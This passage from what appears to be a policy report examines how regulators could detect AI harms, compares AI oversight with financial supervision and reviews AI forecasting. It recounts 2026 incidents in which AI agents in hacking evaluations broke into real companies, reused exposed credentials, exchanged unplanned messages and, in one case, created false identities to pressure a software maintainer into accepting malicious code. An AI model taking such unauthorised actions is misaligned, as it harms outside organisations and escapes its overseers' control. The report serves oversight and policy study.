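Some legal thresholds are also hard to apply, and others are very high. The AI Act counts an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. To monitor for that, a developer would have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data. SB 53 sets clear but very high thresholds for catastrophic harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall well below them.

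DORA's thresholds are in between. They include affecting more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients, an outage of more than 24 hours, and a cost above €100,000. A bank can check these numbers within a day or two. They would be less useful for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the developer can count the conversations but not the people who became ill.

### Harm that never becomes an incident

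Gomez and colleagues also note that reporting rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end, rather than for ongoing conditions such as emotional dependence on chatbots or the gradual spread of false beliefs.

The best evidence about such harms comes from the developers. According to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a conversation distorts a person's view of reality or leads them to act against their own values. They found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

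These statistics show that many people are involved, but not how much harm AI causes. Some of the 500,000 would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, and there is no comparison group to show how many. The two companies also measured different things, so nobody can add their figures together or use them to say which product is safer. Each company published a snapshot, choosing its own definitions and timing.

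Reporting rules work poorly for a harm that is always present. If the harm's existence triggers an alarm, the alarm never stops and people learn to ignore it, but without that trigger the authorities never hear of the harm. Gomez and colleagues propose triggering an alarm when the harm's rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks already treat fraud in a similar way. They expect a certain amount of loss, compare each period's losses with the usual level, and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

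To monitor AI in use, companies and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, then collect data continuously, and finally set the levels at which a company must report. The order matters because a company cannot count a harm that nobody has defined. If governments set these levels first, each developer would in effect choose its own baseline.

The trigger also needs a lot of data. Suppose a developer checks a random million users each week and normally finds 700 with warning signs (0.07%). Chance alone typically moves that number by about 26 (√700), so a rise to 800 would stand out immediately. A hospital that saw 5,000 chatbot users a month would expect only 3.5 with the same signs. If the true rate doubled, it would expect about seven, but it would see seven or more in one month out of 15 even if nothing had changed. The hospital could therefore miss a trend that the developer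 would detect, even if the hospital learned a lot about each patient and the developer didn't know what happened to any of its users.

Gomez and colleagues call this kind of gap "detection asymmetry". Developers can usually see a hazard first but have the least incentive to report it, which is a good argument for making reports compulsory. But developers' data would not always be enough. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and even complete access to every developer's records would not have revealed the pattern.

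A trigger based on change misses harm that has been constant from the start. If the hospital's software has ranked patients from one district as slightly less urgent since the day it was installed, the rate of harm is steady and there is no change to detect. Regulators would therefore need fixed thresholds for particular harms as well as triggers for sudden or sustained increases. Gomez and colleagues include both, which partly addresses the problem.

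### The agent incidents of 2026 as a test of detection

In 2026, AI agents in hacking tests acted against real companies and people outside the tests. These cases are useful for studying detection because several of the organisations involved have published timelines. Conditions for detection were favourable, since the testers were expert organisations with detailed records of what the agents had done. A hospital using a vendor's product would not have such records.

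| Who was testing or commissioned the test | When the agents acted | When the tester recognised it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July (Hugging Face intrusion) | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Google | May | Date not given | September |
| Meta | Date not given | Date not given | 6 August |

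OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages in an unplanned way and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found a serious compromise of an internal system. They took the system offline and made repairs, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

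The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert and six days after the July alert, which left ample time to keep the evaluations switched off. Monitoring picked up the warning signs, but people misjudged them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, even though another team had seen some in May. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response, though such signs are clearer in hindsight.

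Hugging Face noticed the attack without any warning from OpenAI. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort important security signals from routine ones, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later account that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. The last recorded action was on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its response was slower than it wanted.

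Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had informed the police, but didn't know whose system it was or which model powered it. When its investigators asked commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

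On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. They found out after a separate alert on 19 July about agents interfering with OpenAI's internal systems. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had held part of the evidence, and it took them three days of contact to connect it.

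OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had been responsible. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that others in the industry wanted a fuller explanation, while OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 28 July OpenAI said its models had also used exposed credentials for a small number of accounts on other services.

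AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking test in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

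The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff started to review the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the software project, and the other people affected. SC Media reports that it also informed Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI told the public a week later.

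The response was quick, but the agent had been active for up to three days, and the alert depended on the agent using a conspicuous route. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation, and has since begun to introduce it. OpenAI had also run its tests without the automated review system it uses in its commercial products. When it later ran that system on some of the incident's records, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

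Among the incidents with full timelines, Anthropic's went unnoticed the longest. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, beginning in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it first managed to reach had not noticed anything.

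Six of the 141,006 evaluation runs searched were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 of the runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Spot checks are therefore unlikely to catch events this rare, but searching all the records took about a day once Anthropic had a reason to look. OpenAI's public statement prompted the search, and probably helped Anthropic detect the incidents more than any reporting deadline could have.

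Meta announced on 6 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and promised a report once its investigation was complete (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Google had been one of the few large developers without a disclosed lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), but in September it confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes Google as saying that it had made sure the companies knew and that they had suffered no damage. The public learned of the incident from a *Wall Street Journal* report, whose details Google then confirmed (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). A database that relies on news could not have listed the incident until about four months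 after it happened.

One testing company, Irregular, was involved in the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta. It has acknowledged errors in how it set up some of its tests, and because all three developers depended on it, its mistakes affected them all. A regulator that received reports from all three and grouped them by root cause, as the fourth of Gomez and colleagues' criteria requires, might have seen the connection after the second report. But there was little to report in the spring, because Anthropic did not discover its cases until July.

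### Would the law have required a report?

The reporting laws may not have covered even the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The SB 53 clause on deceptive models does not require harm, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not apply, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The EU Code of Practice's category for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better.

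Neither OpenAI's statement of 21 July nor Anthropic's of 30 July mentions a report to a regulator under these laws. The companies may have reported privately, so outsiders cannot use these cases to judge whether the reporting systems work.

A definition of reportable incidents can easily leave out an event that lawmakers want to address. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress on 23 July and named the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the problem. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require developers to report loss of control, deaths and other listed events only when they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The intrusion occurred during a structured test, so this requirement would not cover it. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had publicly disclosed the attack, so its drafters could not have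 had this case in mind.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because evaluators routinely provoke bad behaviour and a regulator has no use for thousands of reports about it. But a better rule would exclude only behaviour that affected nobody outside the test. All five cases in the table would then count.

### What nobody measures yet

None of the monitoring methods described here shows which essential services depend on which AI models. Incident databases cover harm that has become public, reports required by law cover harm that a company has recognised, and usage statistics cover a developer's own customers. A developer may know that a software vendor pays to use its model but not that the vendor sells to 40 hospitals.

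Near misses are mostly invisible too. Aviation authorities investigate them, and industrial safety and banking rules also use them, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report them. There are also no regular figures on how many services could continue by hand if their AI system stopped, or how often different vendors' products make the same mistake on the same day.

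Governments are therefore likely to know less than the companies they oversee. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published in December 2026 after the agent incidents, describes the resulting choice between acting on limited information and waiting for conclusive data that may arrive too late to prevent harm.

On the morning of the faulty update in the invented city, the hospital would record a software problem, the bank a rise in blocked payments and the power company a bad forecast. Each problem might be too small to report. The developer might see more errors than usual without knowing that any of them involved a hospital. The three organisations would have no reason to talk to each other. Even OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had skilled security teams and were already talking, took three days to match their evidence. If each organisation had to record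 the underlying model and its version with every fault, a regulator could see in a few minutes that the faults involved the same model. The hospital would first have to get the model's name from its vendor.

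## What can AI oversight learn from the way financial supervisors watch for crises?

Banks, unlike hospitals and AI developers, already send their supervisors regular figures in a common format. Since the 2008 crisis, supervisors have used such figures to look for danger building up across the financial system, and they have tied one indicator to a specific action. That indicator rose before most of the banking crises on record, but it also gave many false alarms. Supervisors increasingly require protection that doesn't depend on it. AI oversight could copy the reporting and the protection fairly directly, but it would have much more trouble copying the indicators.

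### The credit gap and the buffer tied to it

Banking crises often follow years in which households and companies borrow much faster than the economy grows. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards, uses this pattern to decide when banks should strengthen their finances. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) tells each country to divide all credit to households and non-financial companies by its GDP, and to compare the result with its long-term trend:

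credit gap = (credit / GDP × 100) − trend

If private debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points. The guide calls for no extra capital when the gap is below 2 points and for the maximum, 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, when it is above 10. Between those levels the requirement rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments adjusted for how risky each one is, would need another €2.5 billion of capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

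Supervisors announce an increase in the countercyclical capital buffer up to 12 months ahead, so that banks have time to raise the capital. They can cut the requirement immediately, which lets banks absorb losses in a crisis and keep lending. The buffer may also slow a boom by making credit more expensive, but the Basel Committee regards that as a side benefit.

The Committee counts credit from every kind of lender, including foreign banks and bond investors, because a bank can suffer from a boom that others financed. Counting all credit also prevents lenders from hiding a boom by moving loans outside the banks. An AI regulator would similarly want to count every service that relies on a model, whichever vendor sold it.

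Other indicators did worse in the Committee's comparison. Property prices often stop rising well before a crisis, so an alarm based on them would switch off too early. Bank losses are low in both safe and dangerous booms. Credit is more useful because it grows during the calm periods when bankers take on more risk and price-based measures look reassuring.

### How often the indicator has been right

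Aldasoro and colleagues (2018) tested the credit gap against 30 crises in the Bank for International Settlements study *Early warning indicators of banking crises*. An alarm set at a gap of 9 points went off in the three years before 80% of them. The study's ratio of false alarms to correct predictions, 0.257, implies that the alarm was also on in about 21% of calm periods (0.257 × 0.80).

If banking crises are rare, the alarm will be on mostly when no crisis is near. Suppose a country has a banking crisis every 30 years, so that three of those years lead up to a crisis and 27 are calm. The alarm would be on for about five and a half of the calm years. It would be on for an average of at most 2.4 of the three years before the crisis, even if it never switched off once it had caught the crisis. For at least 70% of the time that the alarm was on, no crisis would be due within three years.

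Some of these false alarms were just early, since the gap often opens five to seven years before a crisis. But a minister who has heard the same warning for six years may well have stopped listening. In June 2017 the gap was above the threshold in Canada and Hong Kong, and neither had a banking crisis in the next three years. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that newer safeguards may have made some countries more resilient without removing the usual warning signs.

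Combining indicators helps. One version of the alarm goes off only if households' debt payments are unusually high relative to their income and property prices were far above trend at some point in the previous three years. It caught 69% of crises and was on in only about 8% of calm periods.

The threshold itself rests on little evidence. In the smaller sample with all the main indicators, 12 of the 19 crises were part of the 2008 crisis, so they were hardly independent tests. In Britain, a threshold of 9 caught the crises of 1991 and 2007, but any threshold above 11.5 would have missed the 2007 crisis. *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* (Kauko and Tölö, 2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and concluded that the trend should follow recent data much more closely than the Basel method allows.

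The gap can also mislead in a recession. If private debt is 150% of GDP and GDP falls by 5%, the ratio rises by almost 8 points even if nobody borrows more. A supervisor who followed the guide mechanically could then require banks to hold more capital just when they needed to use what they had. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to critics, accepts that many of their objections have merit but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

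### From a trigger to a permanent buffer

The Basel Committee never intended the formula to set the buffer by itself. Supervisors have to calculate the gap and publish it regularly, but they can set a different buffer if they explain why. In practice they often depart from the formula. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) found that European authorities follow neither the Basel guide nor the other indicators that the EU's systemic-risk body recommends when they set the buffer. How a country funds its banking supervision was a better predictor of its decisions.

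Döme and Sigmund calculate that if European countries had applied the Basel buffer guide before 2008, banks would have held enough extra capital to cover the €240 billion that governments spent on stabilising them. But the Bank of England's analysis suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. Britain's credit-to-GDP gap was high enough to call for the guide's maximum buffer of 2.5%, which would have been between half and 70% of what was needed.

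Many supervisors keep a capital buffer in place even when nothing looks wrong. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counts at least 17 countries and territories that do this or are preparing to, with normal levels between 0.5% and 2%. Supervisors do this partly because they might fail to identify a risk in time, and partly because some shocks have nothing to do with credit. The Bank of England released its buffer after the Brexit referendum and again when Covid-19 arrived, and no credit indicator could have been used to predict either.

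So the supervisors with the best indicator of systemic risk have chosen to rely on it less. An AI regulator with worse indicators has even more reason to require working fallbacks at all times, and to use warnings mainly to decide when to require more.

### Stress tests and private warnings

A stress test estimates whether banks could survive a particular disaster. Supervisors invent a severe scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and use models to project each bank's losses and remaining capital. A bank that would fall short may have to raise money or pay out less to its shareholders. The Bank of England makes its scenarios harsher when debts and asset prices look more dangerous, and uses the results to help set the capital buffer.

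Stress testing is attractive for AI because no one has to estimate the probability of the scenario being tested. But passing a test gives little information about dangers outside that scenario. Ireland's two largest banks passed a Europe-wide stress test in July 2010, and by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

Shared AI models could expose a similar blind spot. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional tests are poor at capturing the failure of a shared model because they trace what banks owe each other. Two banks that have never lent each other money would look unconnected in such a test even if both used the same model to approve loans.

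The IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also run a joint early-warning exercise, which began in 2009 at the request of the G20. Staff look for unlikely but very damaging combinations of events. They brief finance ministers and central bank governors on them in private, usually twice a year. Meeting in private lets participants discuss a weak country or market without starting a panic. It also means outsiders can't count the correct warnings and the false alarms, so the exercise has no public track record that an AI regulator could learn from.

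### Lists of firms that matter too much

Supervisors also list the institutions whose failure would do the most damage, without trying to predict which will fail. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) names about 30 banks each year, based on scores that give equal weight to five criteria: the three from 2009 (size, substitutability and interconnectedness), plus complexity and cross-border business. Listed banks must hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets and prepare a plan for their own orderly closure.

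Financial supervisors have more recently begun to watch technology suppliers too. DORA, an EU law, requires each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts, and supervisors use the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

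DORA's register is much like the one the invented city lacked, but it is organised around suppliers and contracts, so a bank can complete it without knowing which model its vendor rents. Cecchetti and colleagues add that oversight of critical suppliers is meant to keep their services running and does not cover the systemic risks the suppliers themselves create.

### What financial supervisors say about AI

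In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) on the security flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing. Central banks can order a bank to hand over its accounts, but here they depended on Anthropic's willingness to talk.

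In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August, Bailey called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern, according to the summary from the FSB (2026). He asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of models as a priority, and stressed that financial firms need to be able to recover from attacks and that their critical suppliers must be resilient. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey also wrote that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that his previous two letters had concentrated on other dangers.

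The letter also warns of a more traditional risk. Investors have borrowed more to buy shares while prices are high and optimism about AI is strong, and Bailey thinks this combination could make a market fall worse. Supervisors can follow this risk with their usual tools because they have decades of data on borrowing and share prices. They have nothing comparable for the first risk. The FSB said only that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate.

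Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their report for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. They considered how 11 features of today's AI affect five familiar sources of systemic risk, such as heavy borrowing and a lack of substitutes for an important service. They concluded that the difficulty of monitoring AI worsens all five, and that the concentration of suppliers and the similarity of models each worsen four. These are expert judgements about which links exist, and the researchers did not measure how strong the links are.

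The report concludes that existing financial tools are probably sufficient if supervisors adjust them. For instance, supervisors might need to raise capital requirements for operational failures, or pause trading more readily when automated systems push prices down. But the report acknowledges that AI developers are outside financial supervisors' authority, and that an AI failure in an energy grid could cause a financial crisis by stopping payments. Adjusting the rules for banks would do little about such a failure.

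The data are also old. The report's main table on the use of AI by EU banks comes from a survey of 85 banks in spring 2023, and the researchers warn that it was unlikely to be accurate by autumn 2025, when they wrote. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority have somewhat better figures. In their 2024 survey, 75% of financial firms used AI, outside suppliers provided about a third of the applications, and three companies accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named. Supervisors can use occasional surveys to see that dependence is growing, but not to identify which banks are running a faulty version of a model at a given moment.

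### A proposal to apply the approach to frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) sets out the most complete plan for applying this system to AI. The plan starts with the models that developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

The plan's reporting layer routes warnings to people who can act on them. Company staff, outside testers or government evaluators report dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's training. A government coordinator ranks the reports by severity and sends each one to a standing group of specialists, who have already agreed how to respond to that kind of problem. The coordinator also looks for patterns that no single company could see, such as one method of defeating safeguards that works on two companies' models.

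A second layer measures how much protection each model needs. Its main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the amount of calculation used in training. Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry. Including reach addresses the objection that the AI Act's threshold doesn't account for how widely a model is used.

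Mehta's worked example is an imaginary research agent with about 400 users inside one company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations, its autonomy is 0.70, and its reach is 0.15 because it can write to a system that feeds the company's products. Multiplying these gives 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the true autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and the reach 0.25. The regulator uses these upper values and gets 6.4 × 10^25, which is above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. With fuller disclosure, the company might have stayed below that threshold.

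The next measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. It gives less weight to testers who depend on the company or have limited access to the model.

| Tester | Hours worked | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
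| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 counted hours, so the agent is 412 short. The company's own team would need to work another 1,373 hours to make up the difference. The government institute would need 1,030 hours with its current access but only 412 with full access, which gives the company a good reason to give outsiders full access to the model.

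The last measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its behaviour becomes less reliable during long tasks. Under Mehta's rules the company would have to restrict the agent's network access, suspend its connection to the product system until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, and pay for more outside testing. All the weights and thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has yet tried the scheme on a real model.

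### How the scheme could fail

Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could go wrong. Companies could capture the regulator, or a government could use the reports to spy on and coerce companies. Compliance costs could shut out small developers. Work could move to countries with weaker rules, or continue in secret. Companies might race to pass a threshold before stricter rules apply, or improve their scores without making their models safer.

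This kind of gaming has also happened in banking, where large banks can use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, and some chose assumptions that made the total look small. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor, so that a bank's own figure may not fall below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. Mehta proposes something similar for AI, with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits.

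These remedies don't address a further weakness in the formula. It measures each model's reach relative to the most widely deployed model, so reach would not change if every model became twice as widely used. Society would depend more on AI, but ECAR would rise only if compute or autonomy did. If one model became ten times as popular as its nearest rival, the other models' scores would fall even though they had become no safer. An absolute count of dependent services would better measure a danger that builds up across the whole system.

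Reach can also change suddenly, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation in July 2026. If the imaginary research agent escaped and its reach went from 0.15 to 1, its ECAR would be almost seven times as high. Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models and recalculate the score whenever a deployment changes. Recalculating helps with planned changes, but a regulator would learn of an escape only after somebody noticed it.

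### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

AI has no equivalent of bank capital. A euro of capital absorbs a euro of loss, whether the loss comes from bad mortgages, fraud or a pandemic. More testing may reduce the chance that a model fails, but it doesn't absorb any of the loss if the model fails anyway. A closer counterpart would be a hospital's ability to treat patients safely without its software. That ability protects patients whatever caused the failure, and the hospital can run a drill to measure how many hours it lasts.

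Regulators also have too few cases to calibrate warning thresholds for AI. Economists still disagree about how to calculate a trend after thirty banking crises, and nobody has recorded a society-wide cascade caused by modern AI. Any threshold for such a cascade will therefore be a judgement that regulators revise as near misses accumulate.

AI capabilities also change much faster than credit. Banks can have 12 months to build up a buffer because credit booms last for years. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would grow almost sixfold in 12 months. Mehta therefore suggests reviewing the figures over weeks or a few quarters, and tightening controls at once when a model passes a dangerous-capability threshold. Dependence on AI probably builds up more slowly, as organisations sign contracts and retrain staff, so an indicator like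 the credit gap may work better for dependence than for capabilities.

Mehta names two more differences. Investors constantly reprice a bank's shares and debts, which gives supervisors a check on their own judgment, but no market prices the safety of an AI model. A central bank can also lend to solvent banks in a panic, but no institution can do the equivalent once a misbehaving model has spread. Mehta concedes that ratios and tiers could create false confidence under these conditions, and wants to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them.

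A simpler rule could use the buffer's sliding scale without scoring each model. Suppose the invented city requires no extra preparation while one model supports less than 20% of its essential services. Above that level, every service that uses the model must be able to run without it for a period that rises linearly from zero at 20% to a maximum of 72 hours at 60%. At 40%, the hospital, the bank and the power company would each need to manage for 36 hours. No historical evidence shows that these numbers are right. Even so, the city would have to find out which model each service uses before it could apply the rule.

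## How reliable are forecasts of AI progress and AI catastrophe?

Governments often turn to forecasters because AI has no record of past crises for testing warning indicators, whereas financial supervisors can test theirs against thirty banking crises. Forecasts of AI progress over the next few months or years are somewhat useful, although forecasters have often underestimated its speed. Nobody has shown that forecasters can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and researchers disagree about whether governments should use such estimates.

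### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to assume that a trend will continue. A forecaster picks a measure of AI ability, plots each leading model's score against its release date, fits a line and extends it. If the time horizon of the best model (the length of task it can complete reliably) is H₀ today and doubles every D months, the forecast for t months from now is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Forecasts of AI progress are very sensitive to the assumed doubling time. METR originally estimated that time horizons for software tasks doubled every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* describes a later estimate of about 3.5 months for recent models. Over two years, time horizons would grow 11-fold at the first rate and 116-fold at the second.

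Forecasters who draw a straight line through such data also assume that every doubling of task length is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

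The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 4.2 months, an error that large would put a regulator's estimate of when models will reach a dangerous level off by about five months, even if the regulator knew the growth rate.

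### A break in the trend

Trends can also change suddenly. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 of the company's models, measured on the company's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, by 0.156 a year compared with about 0.022 a year before (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

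Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. If they had set a limit in January 2026 at 0.1 below the loss at the time, they would have had four and a half years to prepare on the old trend, but less than eight months at the new rate.

It is less clear how much faster AI itself is improving. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the lines, and two broad indexes of AI ability show no break at that time. In reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it shows a weaker speed-up.

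In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation for the fast rate: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the rate might not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but does not rule it out.

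Mowshowitz also points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around the time "reasoning" models arrived. Forecasters would have missed that acceleration if they had watched only OpenAI's loss, and the break in 2026 if they had watched only the ability indexes. Governments therefore need several measures, and a reason to think each one is related to the harm they fear.

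### Surveys of experts

Surveys of experts usually report the median, or middle, answer. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. For its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that can beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

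The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Experts put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, but these estimates rest on an assumption that has an 80% chance of holding. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance under that assumption must reach 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80). If it rises steadily between those dates, this happens in about 2057, rather than 2050.

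The panel also forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

The median expert expected AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Even METR's old doubling time of seven months, starting from 1.5 hours, implies eight hours by about September 2027. The experts must have expected progress to slow sharply, but there was no sign of that in the first few weeks.

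Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded and reported. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, because of an error involving a question that asked people to predict how others would later judge something. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, add that surveyed experts usually have no training in forecasting, and that a list of dates does not show why they disagree or what would change their minds.

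### Tournaments and prediction markets

Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to be accurate. Organisers write questions with clear deadlines, participants give probabilities and revise them as news arrives, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. Combining several people's forecasts can improve accuracy because their individual errors partly cancel out.

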